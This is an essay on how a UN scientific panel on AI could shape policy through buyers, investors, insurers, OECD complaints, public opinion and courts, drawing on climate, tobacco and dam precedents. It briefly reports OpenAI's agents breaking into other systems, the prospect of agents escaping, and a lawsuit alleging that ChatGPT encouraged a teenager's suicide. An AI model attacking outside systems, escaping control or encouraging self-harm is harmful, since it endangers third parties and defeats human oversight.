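| Shareholders | A vote asking the board to commission a report | The board can ignore the vote, but shareholders can oppose its directors |

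Governments are among the largest customers of AI companies, but they do not always use their buying power to make AI safer. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. Tanner and colleagues report that it requires the government to end its contracts with any AI company that keeps restricting official uses of its models. A developer that forbids a risky use could therefore lose American government business. A health service or a bank could use its buying power to press for safer AI, but only if it buys enough to matter and can switch to another supplier.

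Lenders usually care most about getting their money back. In 2023 CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI developers, borrowed $2.3 billion and pledged its Nvidia chips as security. That pledge protects the lender even if the models trained on the chips are unsafe. Many banks also apply the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social standards, to large construction projects. Some lenders drew on an expert report about large dams published in 2000. Standards like these suit findings about a data centre's use of water or power better than findings about a model's behaviour.

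Insurers have started to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. A business whose policy has such a clause must pay for that harm itself, so it has more reason to ask its AI supplier for evidence of safety. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead links insurance for AI agents to an audit against its own safety standard. Both approaches work best for frequent, moderate losses, because insurers have no claims history they can use to price a catastrophe.

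Shareholders have voted on AI at several technology companies. In February 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple's shareholders to vote for a proposal that the company publish a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. About 37% of the votes were in favour, so the proposal failed. Even if a majority votes for a proposal, the result is usually only advisory, and at Alphabet and Meta the founders hold enough voting power to defeat any proposal.

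Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 opened the way for shareholder proposals at a leading developer that sells little except AI. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion. Under US rules in 2025, an investor had to hold at least $25,000 of shares for a year before filing a proposal, or a smaller amount for longer. If those rules still apply, someone who bought at the listing cannot file until November 2027, though earlier investors might qualify sooner.

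In the meantime, investors can ask questions about the company's own reports. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company's progress against its charter and ends with comments from its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and before the listing the company had given the trust the power to choose most of its directors. An investor could ask the trust to say in the next edition whether outsiders have checked Anthropic's risk thresholds.

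Investors may not want to ask. Anthropic's share sale set a record even though critics had published a statement about the risks the company was taking the day before the listing. The statement has since gathered more than 1,000 signatures.

### Complaints under the OECD guidelines

Someone who is neither a customer nor an investor can complain about a company under the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. About 50 governments, including the United States but not China, have adopted these standards for responsible business. Each must run a national contact point, an office that receives the complaints. In 2023 governments revised the guidelines so that companies' duty to look for and prevent harm covers the technology they develop and sell.

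A complaint goes through three main stages:

1. The complainant names the company, the part of the guidelines it has broken and the evidence.
2. The contact point decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If so, it offers to mediate.
3. The contact point publishes a statement on the outcome, which may include recommendations to the company.

The process often takes a year or more. A company can refuse mediation, and the contact point cannot fine it or order it to do anything.

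If a company is based in a country that has not adopted the guidelines, such as China, campaigners can still reach it through its business partners in countries that have. In 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a human rights organisation, filed a complaint about AI surveillance in Switzerland, which has adopted the guidelines. It complained to the Swiss contact point about the bank UBS and its links to Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer whose cameras the authorities have used to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

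The UN panel's findings could help at the first stage, because a company cannot easily call a risk unforeseeable after 40 experts have described it. The complainant would still have to show what the particular company did wrong. For a developer that checks its own risk thresholds, a modest remedy could be for the two sides to agree on an outside assessor and a date for publishing the results.

### Whether a panel can take credit for Anthropic's delay

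On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposes five principles for AI legislation. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work.

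A leading developer slowed down to improve its safeguards after the UN panel had warned that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. Under the four-step test, the panel has little reason to claim credit, though this looks like the response it might have hoped for.

Amodei did not mention any expert panel in his announcement of the delay, which is reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic wanted to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said that no incident had caused the delay.

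In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two wider reasons for slowing down: AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies' systems. For the second reason, he linked to METR's investigation. The UN panel's brief of 21 September used the same investigation, which could explain any similarity between the two texts. The brief came too late to influence the essay. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei published this essay eleven weeks before his second one, which puts it about a week before the brief.

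There is better evidence that employees influenced Amodei. In July, 1,386 people who work at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Amodei used the same phrase for his plan and linked to their statement. Politics may also have influenced him. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of Congress in January and want to regulate AI. A developer therefore has good reason to propose its own principles first.

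The panel's July report could still have influenced people at Anthropic who did not cite it. Only they could confirm this, so an observer should ask them.

Another of Anthropic's commitments fits the panel's finding on thresholds better than the delay does. In September Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether the company follows its safety practices. He wrote in November that this work had begun. The promise came after the panel's report and would close much of the gap the panel described. But by May 2025, before the General Assembly had created the panel, Anthropic had already promised outside reviews of its framework, so it was already moving in this direction.

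The delay may also matter less than it appears. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. So little time is lost partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since Anthropic can lose part of its lead without AI progress in general slowing by much.

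Lifland expects more from another step described in the same essay. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that morning. This weakens the argument that a delay is too costly for a listed company, although one morning's trading does not prove that shareholders like delays.

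### The companies' case for setting standards themselves

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" for his theory of how a careful company improves the whole industry. If one developer adopts a safety practice and still succeeds, competitors can no longer say that the practice is impossible. They can copy the techniques that developer publishes, and they have a reason to, because good engineers prefer responsible employers. Amodei writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

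Developers also know their models better than any legislator, and can change a safety practice in days, while a parliament needs months or years. Stanton reports that Amodei still warns against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, and his five principles would make outside testing compulsory.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company that races to lead on safety also encourages others to race on capabilities, and that even the best current practice is inadequate. Amodei partly agrees, writing that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In September, Burke's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* questioned the companies' motives, asking what they stood to gain from warning about their own products.

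Anthropic's record on legislation partly supports the critics. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. But a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing.

The scores from Stelling and colleagues are a rough test of the theory. They calculated that a company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median. Good practices exist, but most companies have not copied them. The frameworks were still new, so the practices may spread with time. However, the loosening of commitments to pause development suggests that companies can also copy one another in weakening them.

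The UN panel could use the companies' argument without recommending anything. It could publish the strongest practice in each area, name the company that follows it and count how many others do. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a role similar to an executive risk officer in detail, while eight of the other eleven companies did not mention one. A shareholder or customer could use this finding to ask any of the eight why it had no such officer when a competitor did.

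## Public pressure and court cases

Most people do not own shares in an AI developer or sign large contracts with one, but they can vote, protest and sue. In July, Ressa said that the facts would have to go to citizens if governments did not act. Appealing to citizens works only if people hear of a report, believe it and care enough to act, and if officials then respond.

Suppose that 5% of a country's 10 million adults hear of a panel's report, 80% of those believe it, and 2% of the believers each send a letter to a member of parliament, for a total of 8,000 letters. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate where extra effort would help most. Convincing the other 20% would add 2,000 letters, while doubling either the number of people who hear of the report or the share of believers who write would add 8,000.

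### Whether people hear of the reports and believe them

Probably few people have heard of the UN panel or the International AI Safety Report, though no published poll seems to have measured this. According to the United Nations transcript of the July briefing, Ressa called governments the panel's "primary audience", though she said the public was never far from its members' minds.

Many people still underestimate how widely climate scientists agree, even after more than 30 years of IPCC assessments. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, asked 10,527 people what share of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. The answer is at least 97%, but the average guess was 85%, and 72% guessed too low. Most participants lived in cities and had a university degree. Earlier surveys in six European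 countries found average guesses of 65% to 71%. An AI panel should therefore not expect its first report to reach most of the public.

The main purpose of the study was to test what happens when people learn the true figure. In July and August 2023 the researchers recruited participants online, mostly without pay, for what they described as a survey about popular news topics. A computer randomly assigned each person to read one of three messages:

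- The classic message stated that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.
- The updated message added that 88% of climate scientists agree that it constitutes a crisis.
- The control message stated that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

Participants next read about a science fiction film as a distraction, and then answered questions about their beliefs, their worry and whether society should do more or less about climate change. The table compares the classic message with the control. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers. The last column converts the effect size into the share of the control group that an average reader of the classic message would exceed, assuming answers follow a bell curve. If the message had no effect, that share would be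 50%.

| Outcome | Effect size | Share of control group exceeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

People accepted the fact but hardly changed their minds about what society should do. The evidence against any effect on support for action is weak, and an effect would have been hard to find because participants read one sentence once and answered a single broad question about action. Many of them probably supported action already, which left little room for an increase. Većkalov and colleagues also did not test whether a change in belief leads to a change in support later. Still, the result gives little reason to expect facts alone to create pressure on governments.

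Two other results are more encouraging for a neutral panel. The message corrected people's guesses more if they were right-leaning or distrusted climate scientists, mainly because their first guesses were further off. Adding the word "crisis" did not increase worry or support for action, so a panel may lose little by leaving such language out.

An AI panel would struggle to write an equivalent message about the most serious risks, because experts disagree about them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Većkalov and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a little visible disagreement among scientists can weaken a consensus message. Publishing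 dissenting views, as Tucker and colleagues propose, could therefore weaken the panel's message. The panel could limit this effect by separating its members' disagreements about the future from facts they all agree on, such as the lack of outside checks on developers' risk thresholds.

### Support for regulation without much pressure

Most people already agree with much of what campaigners want on AI regulation. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025), 80% of the 3,128 American adults surveyed chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, while 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that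 it would go too far. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, found that 70% thought regulation was necessary.

These polls came out before the UN panel had any members, so its work cannot have produced the majorities. Respondents also didn't have to give anything up to support safety rules. Someone who prefers such rules in a survey may still vote on housing or taxes, and a politician who knows this can ignore that preference with little risk of losing their vote.

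Even large majorities often fail to get the policy they want. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it about 43% of the time. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the preferences of affluent people and interest groups, the average citizen's preference had almost no separate influence. Other political scientists reply that affluent and middle-income Americans want the same thing on most issues, which makes their influence hard to separate. On AI, however, large companies lobby on most of the bills that matter, so the finding is a reason to be cautious about the last link in Ressa's chain.

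Two appeals in 2025 tried to turn this general support into specific requests. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations backed one of them, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, but it has not yet led to an agreement. Two days after Ressa announced the call, Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. He said much the same in 2026.

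The second appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, came from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025. It asked for a ban on developing AI that would outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bengio and more than 100,000 other people signed it within weeks. In a poll of American adults that the institute commissioned, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all. The institute campaigns for this position, so the Gallup and Pew figures are better evidence of public opinion.

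No leading developer stopped its work because of the statement. But in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, 2026), which has not become law. The bill proposes nearly what the statement called for eleven months earlier, so the statement may have helped to inspire it, but the incidents at OpenAI over the summer are at least as likely to explain its timing.

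### Where voters did change policy

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures to restrict the construction of data centres, which house the computers that run AI. Voters opposed the data centres in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites a count by CNBC. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

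Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Households can see their electricity bills rise and know which building to blame, but they cannot see whether an outsider has checked a developer's risk thresholds. The votes show that the public can defeat a well-funded industry over AI, but they are not evidence that warnings about losing control of AI persuaded anyone.

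The form of the vote also mattered, because voters in a ballot measure make the decision themselves and do not have to wait for officials to respond. Opponents had already organised in these towns, so the results probably overstate opposition elsewhere. A company that loses in one town can also look for a site in another, so a vote can protect the first town's water without changing how anyone develops AI.

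A panel could still be useful to these voters. Ressa said at the July briefing that nobody can compare the energy and water footprints of AI systems because there is no common standard for reporting them. A thematic brief on how much energy and water data centres use, and what their operators do not disclose, would reach people who are already deciding the question. It would also help a town where the fears were exaggerated.

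### Who should campaign

If the UN panel urged citizens to put pressure on their governments, those governments could treat it as an opponent and dismiss its next report as campaign material. The evidence for this danger is mixed. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of several statements by a fictional climate scientist. Participants found him about as credible when he called for action on climate change in general as when he only reported a finding, but less credible when he called for more nuclear power stations.

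The experiment measured how the American public reacted to one scientist. A UN panel depends on governments for its mandate and much of its money, and a government can react more strongly than a survey respondent. Still, the result suggests that the risk comes mostly from backing a particular policy, which the panel's mandate already excludes.

Others can use a panel's findings in campaigns and in court. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, has never sued a government, but a Dutch environmental foundation used one of its figures to win a court order against the state. But campaigners may quote the worst case and leave out the uncertainty, and readers may then blame the panel. The panel can protect itself by correcting its supporters' errors as publicly as its critics'.

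### What a report can prove in court

A judge cannot order a government or company to obey an expert report. A claimant first needs a legal duty that already exists, such as a human right, a contract or the general duty to take reasonable care. The report can then help to prove three things:

1. **What science knew.** The court can rely on the report for facts that neither side can establish alone.
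2. **What the defendant could foresee.** As with complaints under the OECD guidelines, a public warning from before the harm makes it harder to plead surprise.
3. **The standard of care.** The report may describe precautions that a careful company or government would have taken.

Hogan Lovells' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an article by two of the law firm's litigators, calls the report of the same name "more like a litigation risk map" than a technology forecast. For example, the report found that tests before release often fail to predict how a system performs in use. A customer suing over a faulty AI system could cite this finding to argue that the supplier should have tested the system with real users and data instead of relying on benchmark scores.

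The same report can help the defendant. It describes AI systems as hard to predict, so a developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen a particular failure. Hogan Lovells thinks uncertainty alone is unlikely to excuse a company that fell below ordinary standards of care. But the court would judge the company's safeguards by what people knew at the time, so a report published after the harm does little to show what was foreseeable.

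A developer could also argue that its competitors take no more care than it does. In the American case of the *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The UN panel's finding that no outsider verifies the leading developers' thresholds could therefore support either side, since it shows that a developer without outside checks was following normal practice and that this practice had a known weakness.

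Proof that AI is risky in general also does not show that a particular model caused a particular injury. The International AI Safety Report notes that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility. A company's own logs and emails are usually better evidence of causation than any panel's report.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. An injured user could respond by citing an earlier panel report that described the same kind of defect.

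### Urgenda and the 25% target

The Dutch foundation Urgenda sued to make the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions faster. In 2015 a court ordered the state to cut them by at least 25% from the 1990 level by the end of 2020. An appeals court upheld the order in 2018, as did the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019).

That number came from the IPCC. In 2007 the panel described a scenario in which warming would probably stay below 2 °C if developed countries cut their emissions by 25–40% by 2020. The Dutch government did not dispute the science. The panel had not told any country to make these cuts. The legal duty came from Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect life and private and family life. Under these articles, a state that knows of a real and immediate risk to people must take suitable measures against it.

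The IPCC's figure alone would probably not have been enough. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands also relied on the fact that nearly every government had repeatedly endorsed the 25–40% range at climate conferences. The Netherlands had aimed for 30% until 2011, then lowered its target to 20% without explaining why a 20% target was responsible. The judges chose the bottom of the range and let the government decide how to reach it, which helped them answer the objection that they were making policy.

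The government then closed a coal-fired power station years earlier than planned and limited the use of others. Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level. The pandemic and mild weather contributed to the drop, and emissions rose slightly in 2021, so the order was only partly responsible. The order came 12 years after the IPCC published the 25% figure.

A similar case about AI would lack most of these elements. The UN panel has not published a figure like the 25–40% range, and governments have not endorsed one. The closest equivalent is a statement from the 2024 Seoul summit, in which the European Union and 27 countries, including the Netherlands, agreed to work on thresholds for severe AI risks before the next summit in France, but they did not adopt any there. A claimant could ask a government to explain why it dropped the work, but a judge would have no agreed threshold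 to enforce.

American courts are less likely to give such orders. In *Juliana v. United States*, 21 young people sued the federal government over climate change. In 2020 a federal appeals court accepted that they had strong evidence of harm, but ruled two to one that it had no power to order the remedy they wanted. It told them to take their case to the political branches or the voters.

### KlimaSeniorinnen and a government that resists

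A Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women argued that its government's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found by 16 votes to one that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024). The judges also found unanimously that Switzerland had denied the association access to a court.

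The judges used IPCC reports to establish that climate change was causing deadly heat and that, to keep warming within 1.5 °C, the world could emit only a limited amount more carbon dioxide. Switzerland had not set a limit on its own total emissions (a carbon budget) or any equivalent. The duty again came from Article 8 of the human rights convention, which the court interpreted as requiring governments to quantify their emissions limits, show whether they are meeting them and update them using the best available evidence.

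The finding about access to a court may be just as useful to other experts. The European Court of Human Rights registry's summary of *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) lists a "failure to consider compelling scientific evidence" among the faults of the Swiss courts. Judges in Europe therefore take a legal risk if they dismiss a case without looking at the science.

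Good science does not remove the procedural obstacles, however. The Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* describes two other climate cases that the court decided on the same day, one brought by young people from Portugal and one by a former French mayor. The court rejected both without ruling on whether the governments had done enough, because the young people had not tried the Portuguese courts first and the former mayor no longer lived in the town he said was at risk. Procedure also limited the Swiss case, where the court accepted the association's claim about climate policy but not those of four women who had sued as individuals.

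Switzerland has been slow to comply with the judgment. In June 2024 both chambers of its parliament declared that the country had already done enough. The Committee of Ministers, through which governments supervise compliance with the court's judgments, later invited Switzerland to consider setting up an independent climate council. The Swiss government refused on 30 September 2026. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes the refusal as part of a "pattern of resistance" since the judgment.

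The committee declined to close the case in a decision published on 4 December 2026, and will return to it by December 2027 (La Télé, *La Suisse sommée de clarifier ses intentions climatiques*, 2026). It saw "certain risks" that Switzerland would miss its 2030 targets (Ziegler, *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling*, 2026). The campaigners who supported the women read the decision as confirming that Switzerland has not met its obligations (Greenpeace Switzerland, *Switzerland still failing to comply with landmark climate judgment*, 2026). A government that loses in court can still delay, but it has to keep explaining itself to other governments.

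### What the world court took from the IPCC

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between countries, what international law requires governments to do about climate change. In an unusual step, the judges met privately in November 2024 with the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and eight other climate scientists to better understand the findings, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ*. The court adopted its opinion unanimously on 23 July 2025, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) records.

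The court treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science, and noted that the countries taking part agreed. It applied them to a duty that existed long before the climate treaties: a country must act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. According to the text in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), evidence affects that duty in several ways:

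- If generally recognised evidence makes significant harm highly probable, governments must take more care.
- They must actively look for the scientific information they need, as far as their resources allow.
- Scientific uncertainty does not justify delay, and a government that disregards plausible signs of a risk fails in its duty.
- Governments must regulate private companies as well as their own agencies, and enforce the rules.

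The opinion is not legally binding, as JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025) points out, and the court did not find any particular country in breach. Its effect depends on who uses it. In January 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the Netherlands had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, from climate change. Greenpeace relied on the opinion in that case, but also on the Swiss judgment, which already bound Dutch courts more directly.

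Nobody knows whether the ICJ would apply the same reasoning to AI, since its opinion concerns the environment. The court's older rule that a country may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another country's rights might fit. The court applied this rule in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, when it held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters. It found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned anyone. Australia could make a similar argument against the United States if an American company's agents broke into Australian government systems again. But the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, so Australia probably could not bring the case without American consent.

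### What "we did not know" means in law

What states knew mattered in the Dutch case, in the ICJ's opinion and in *Corfu Channel*. Guterres was making a political point when he said "We can no longer say we did not know," but the point also has legal implications. According to the official text, the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he also said the assessment was going to every government that morning. A claimant could argue that after 1 July 2026 no government can plausibly plead ignorance of the risks the panel described.

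That date will not help with earlier events. OpenAI's agents began breaking into other systems in May, and a claimant suing over those incidents would need older evidence, such as the first International AI Safety Report of January 2025 or the company's own test results. The claimant would also have to show that the defendant knew of the relevant danger, and a general warning that safeguards lag behind capabilities is weak proof that it knew about a specific fault in one model. The September brief is more useful because it describes how particular safeguards failed. If another developer's agents escape in the same way in 2027, that developer will find it hard to claim that it did not expect the failure.

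No court appears to have cited the UN panel's reports or the International AI Safety Report in a published judgment by early December 2026, and Hogan Lovells names no such case. No regulator is publicly known to have based a binding decision on any of these reports. California's legislature has used the International AI Safety Report as evidence for a bill. A regulator may have drawn on a report without naming it, and lower-court filings are hard to search, so an early citation could easily go unnoticed.

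It is too soon to call this a failure, since Urgenda won its first judgment eight years after the IPCC published the figure it relied on. The first citation of an AI report may come in an ordinary lawsuit against a company. In August 2025, for instance, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was defectively designed and had encouraged him. At the July briefing, Ressa said the UN panel had discussed a thematic brief on children. If the panel publishes one, families in later cases could use it to show what developers knew about such dangers.

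Opposing lawyers would then examine how the panel had worked. The European Court of Human Rights said it gave weight to the IPCC's reports partly because of how the IPCC chooses literature, reviews and approves its reports, and corrects errors. The UN panel's findings don't have government approval, and it began work without rules of procedure. Publishing its method and a list of corrections would therefore also make its findings harder to discredit in court.

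## How long earlier reports waited and what changed

Some expert reports took decades longer to lead to action than the one in the Urgenda case, and governments never carried out the recommendations of others. Cases on smoking, large dams, agriculture, pandemics and mass atrocities show how long the delay can be and what ends it.

### Smoking

Researchers in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950. In January 1954 American cigarette makers ran an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, disputing the evidence and promising to pay for more research.

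In March 1962 the Royal College of Physicians of London published *Smoking and Health*. The doctors asked for higher tobacco taxes, limits on advertising and sales to children, and restrictions on smoking in public places. Britain ended cigarette advertising on television in 1965. But England did not ban smoking in enclosed public places and workplaces until July 2007, 45 years after the report.

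The American report came in January 1964 from a committee of ten experts advising the Surgeon General, Luther Terry. He had let the tobacco industry and health organisations strike names from the list of candidates, so the companies could not easily call the committee biased. Like the UN panel, the committee had to assess the evidence and leave policy to others. It concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and that the danger justified "appropriate remedial action", but it did not say what that action should be.

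Within about a week of this finding, the Federal Trade Commission proposed compulsory health warnings on packets and in advertisements. The companies appealed to Congress, which passed a weaker law in 1965. It required a mild warning on packets from January 1966 and stopped states from requiring a stronger one. Supporters of a federal ban on state AI laws want a similar limit on states. But the 1965 law also required yearly reports to Congress on smoking and health, which kept the evidence in front of legislators.

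About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and 37% in 1970. Later reports gave governments new reasons to act. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that other people's smoke causes lung cancer in non-smokers, which weakened the argument that smoking was a private choice. In the 1990s, lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over internal papers showing they had known much more about the dangers than they admitted. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

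Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor and former prime minister of Norway, made a global tobacco treaty a priority when she became head of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1998. Governments adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and it entered into force on 27 February 2005, 41 years after the American report. The United States has signed it but not ratified it.

### Dams

The World Bank and the conservation organisation IUCN helped set up the World Commission on Dams in 1998, after years of protest against dams that the Bank had financed. Its 12 members included dam builders and opponents of dams. In November 2000 they reported that dams had brought considerable benefits, but had too often done unacceptable harm to people and nature. They estimated that dams had displaced 40–80 million people.

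The World Commission on Dams proposed five core values, seven strategic priorities and 26 guidelines. Most governments and organisations accepted the values and priorities but disagreed about the guidelines, according to Moore, Dore and Gyawali (2010) in *The World Commission on Dams + 10*. The most disputed idea was that any dam affecting indigenous peoples should require their "free, prior and informed consent".

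James Wolfensohn, the World Bank's president, said at the launch that the critical test was whether borrowing countries would accept the recommendations. His staff then asked several of them. China's government suggested retitling the report "Anti-dams and anti-development", India called the guidelines unacceptable, and Brazil warned that they could paralyse the financing of new dams. In 2003 the Bank announced that it would not comply with the 26 guidelines, for three reasons:

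- A right to consent would let one group veto a decision that the state had made for everyone.
- The guidelines would cut off lending to countries that were not negotiating with their neighbours over shared rivers, when the Bank preferred to stay involved.
- Several rounds of negotiation would make it practically impossible to build any dam.

These details come from *Overreach and Response* (Briscoe, 2010). John Briscoe was not a neutral observer, because he was the Bank's senior water adviser, led its review of the report and was the main author of its 2003 strategy. Campaigners accused the Bank of lobbying its borrowers to reject the guidelines. The Bank denied this, but the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported similar accusations from people close to the commission. Even if the Bank did lobby, China and India had their own reasons to reject the guidelines. China had withdrawn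 its commissioner in 1998, before the report came out.

The commission's way of working contributed to the refusal. Patrick McCully, a leader of the anti-dam movement, wrote that keeping governments from substantive power in the process was vital to its success. Excluding governments helped the members agree on an ambitious text, but those same governments then had to carry it out. Briscoe adds that the commission did not show a draft to the stakeholders who were supposed to see one. He also counts more than 60 uses of "compliance" in the guidelines chapter. The chair, Kader Asmal, insisted that the guidelines were only guidance, but governments had already read them as conditions for loans.

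Other lenders used the report anyway. German and Swedish aid agencies adopted its recommendations, and two large public banks, the European Investment Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, announced in 2005 that they would take them into account, according to River Resource Hub's *Governments and funders that endorse the WCD recommendations*. According to the same page, the banks' statements were not mandatory policies. Moore and colleagues observe that smaller national aid agencies took up the recommendations more readily than the large international lenders did.

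The European Union made the strongest rule in 2004, when it decided which foreign projects could earn credits for use in its carbon market. For hydropower projects above 20 megawatts, member states had to ensure that developers respected relevant international guidelines, including the commission's. Developers who wanted to sell credits in Europe therefore had a financial reason to follow the guidelines, even if their own governments had rejected them. But the rule did not affect dams that needed no credits, and the EU stopped accepting foreign credits in its carbon market after 2020.

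The idea of consent also survived. The UN General Assembly included it in a declaration on indigenous rights in 2007. In 2016 the World Bank adopted a version for its own projects, 13 years after refusing the commission's. Under the Bank's version, a community can count as consenting even if some members object, which partly avoids the veto the Bank had feared.

It is much less clear whether any of this improved dams. Moore and colleagues summarise a study that compared two Vietnamese dams from different periods and found that better resettlement policies may bring only limited improvements in the affected communities. Dye and Saklani conclude in *Dams for development* that the World Bank's hydropower policies still do not resolve concerns about participation and the environment.

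Borrowers also found another lender in China. The World Bank's funding for dams rose from nothing in 1999 to $1 billion in 2008, but China soon overtook it, according to AlterNet's *How We Lost Our Best Opportunity to Ensure Safer Dams* (2010). A loan condition has less force when the borrower can get the money elsewhere. Safety conditions on AI could weaken in the same way if customers can buy a similar model from a developer in a country that doesn't impose them.

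### Agriculture

The World Bank also helped to start the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), this time with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. About 400 experts took part. The governing bureau had 30 representatives from governments and 30 from companies, farmers' groups, campaigners and international bodies.

IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* concluded that research had greatly increased harvests but had often done little for the poorest people, and had damaged soil, water and wildlife. The experts wanted research to pay more attention to small farmers and the environment, but they described their work as "policy relevant, but not policy prescriptive" and offered options instead of recommendations, much as the UN panel does.

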